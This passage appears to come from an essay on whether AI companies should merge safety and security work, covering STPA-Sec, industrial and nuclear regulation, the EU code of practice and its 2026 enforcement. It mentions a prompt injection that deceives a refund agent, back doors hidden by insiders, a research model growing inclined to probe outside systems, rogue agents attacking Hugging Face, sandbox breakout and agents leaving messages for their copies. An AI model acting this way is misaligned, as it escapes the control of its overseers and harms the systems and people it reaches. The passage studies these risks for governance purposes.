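5. They ask how each harmful order could come about, by accident or by attack.

The analysts consider an attacker only at the fifth step. The agent might order a refund for shoes nobody has returned because the warehouse sent it the wrong record, or because a customer used hidden text to tell it the shoes had arrived. In both cases the agent is acting on false information about the warehouse, and the remedy is the same, since the payment system can wait until someone has scanned the shoes. The retailer's security chief and head of customer service had each left this risk off their lists. The analysts would find it by starting from the loss, without first deciding whose risk it was.

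Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, defends merging the ideas of safety and security as well as their methods. She points out that people can define the two terms however they like, so a definition should be judged by whether it helps solve the problem. Her own definition covers both, and she concludes from it that security should be about more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

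That test doesn't always favour a merged definition. STPA-Sec can show that a customer might deceive the agent, but the retailer still needs a threat model to estimate how hard customers will try. The method also depends on its first step, in which analysts list the losses to prevent. If analysts at an AI company leave out the theft of unused model weights, the later steps won't lead them to consider it. A diagram of who controls what is also harder to draw for a language model than for a payment system, because nobody can simply read off the model's internal representation of the warehouse.

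The evidence that joint analysis finds more problems is thin. STPA's developers reported in 2013 and 2014 that it found the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many in which no component had failed, apparently with less work. They didn't say how many systems or analysts were involved, and the comparisons tested only the safety method. The security extension had shown promise only in early case studies, and a formal comparison with professional attackers was still under way. *SAFE and Secure* describes another joint method, SAFE, which combines a security model of adversaries with a safety engineer's categories of faults, so that analysts can record what goes wrong in a component separately from why. The design is sensible, but that doesn't show that it finds more problems.

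The International Electrotechnical Commission joins safety and security in its guidance for factories and other industrial plants. Its 2019 technical report IEC TR 63069 explains how to use the functional safety standard IEC 61508 together with the industrial security standards in the IEC 62443 series. Security specialists assess the threats and choose measures that protect the safety systems. Safety specialists then assess those systems, assuming that the protection works. If a measure on one side would interfere with the other, the two groups have to resolve the conflict.

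This division suits a factory, where engineers can put a safety controller on a closed network. It suits an email agent less well, because hostile text arrives through the same channel as the agent's ordinary work. The safety specialists also have to recheck their assumption whenever someone finds a way round the protection, as in Zhao's example of the car update.

The International Atomic Energy Agency also treats nuclear safety and security as separate subjects, and asks operators to make sure that measures for one don't compromise the other. A thick concrete wall serves both, since it keeps radiation in and attackers out. A locked door can improve security but reduce safety, because it delays intruders but also an operator rushing to close a valve.

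The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same idea in a rule, 10 CFR 73.58. Before changing a power plant's equipment, working conditions or security, the operator must assess whether the change could harm safety or security. If it finds a conflict, it must tell the staff concerned and compensate for the problem. For instance, it might post a guard at scaffolding beside a fence until the repair crew takes the scaffolding down.

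AI companies could copy this rule without reorganizing. It would have required Anthropic to check how well its older model resisted prompt injection before sending flagged requests to that model. But a review of planned changes can't catch unplanned ones. OpenAI's research model became more inclined to probe outside systems during a training run, and there was no proposal to review.

### The EU's joint chapter

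The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to cover AI safety and AI security in one document. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Developers can show that they comply by following the code, which is voluntary, or by other means.

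A company that signs the chapter writes one framework for both safety and security. It identifies the risks from a model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, leaving a margin in case someone or something gets round its protections. If the risks are too high, the company adds safety measures, security measures or both, and assesses the model again. It promises not to proceed with developing, selling or using the model until the risks are acceptable.

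| | Safety measures | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the risks from the model acceptable, largely by shaping its behaviour and use | Prevent theft of the model, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| Adversaries | The measures must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model | The company must say whom it is defending against, including insiders |
| Examples | Cleaning training data, filtering answers, training the model to refuse, giving access in stages | Measures listed in an appendix, or others that achieve the same aims |
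| Exemption for weaker models | None of this kind | Models less capable than one that anybody can download |

The chapter settles some disputed cases by assigning, for example, resistance to jailbreaks to safety and insiders to security. It treats the two kinds of work as different but makes the company answer for their combined result, as Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends for the whole industry.

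The exemption in the last row makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It makes less sense for tampering, because an employee who hides a back door in a less capable model can still harm everyone who uses it.

Before selling a model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a single report covering both safety and security. The AI Office receives it unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, and the public gets a summary where necessary. This is a reasonable answer to the conflict over openness because it sorts information by who will read it rather than by which team produced it. The company may have to update the report after a serious incident or a near miss.

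The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers aren't on the list. Many of the signatories don't make models powerful enough for that chapter to apply, so the number of signatures overstates its reach. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have the chapter's duties.

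### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

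The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this threat was new in connection with specific incidents.

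The summer's break-ins became the first real test of the EU's AI rules. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Under security, the office asks whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

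A practical advantage of a joint instrument is that the office could ask one company about its barriers and its evaluations at the same time, without first deciding whether the break-in was a safety or a security failure.

The boundary between research and products on the market may cause more trouble than the one between safety and security. Lawyers told reporters that the AI Act does not cover testing because it exempts research, and nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. Under the code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, risk management should cover development both before and after a model goes on sale. That is more than these lawyers think the law requires, but breaking a voluntary promise may not be enough to justify a fine. Virkkunen, however, considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The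 News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

It is too early to say whether the chapter has made any model safer. The reported enforcement so far consists mainly of questions, and Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

### Merger or a lighter arrangement

A full merger would give one person the authority to weigh a safety gain against a security loss. But everything would then follow that person's priorities, and companies would lose a second opinion they sometimes need. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend a compromise, with "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security within one risk-management function. They warn that a company that manages the two in isolation will miss risks.

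A lighter arrangement needs three things. The first is a shared set of definitions, so that a security analyst who reads "incident" in a safety report knows whether anyone was hurt. It is enough for a company to write down that a successful prompt injection counts as both a vulnerability and a fault in the model's behaviour, without settling the philosophical question.

It also needs a named owner for each case that involves both safety and security. The EU code partly does this by having companies assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The owner of a risk manages both the measures against it and the response to serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a legal analysis, gives companies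 a checklist for assigning these responsibilities because it found that this part of the code's rules on responsibility needed the most clarification. An event may match no listed risk, so somebody should also own unclassified cases until they have a permanent owner.

The third requirement is a set route for passing reports between the teams, with a deadline and a duty to reply. Forms can help, as with the OECD essay's proposal to add security questions to incident reports, but the route fails if the person sorting the reports doesn't recognise which ones concern both teams. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 50 concern both teams. The sorter sends 40 of those to both teams but misses the other 10, which reach only one. If both teams read everything to find the 10 missed reports, they have 960 extra reports to read. At five minutes each, that takes 80 hours a month,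 or about half of one person's job.

A company whose agents can reach the internet should probably accept that drawback, at least for reports about those agents. A small start-up may not need to, because it has in effect already merged the two fields: the same two or three people read everything. Its main risk is that none of them knows much about one of the fields.

For a large developer, keeping safety and security separate, with one owner for each case that involves both, looks better than a full merger. This keeps the specialists and their separate judgements, and solves most of the problems a merger is supposed to solve. But it will fail if the owner can only call meetings. For example, if an agent starts leaving messages for its copies, the owner must be able to cut off its access that day and stop the training run that produced it, even if two other managers object.
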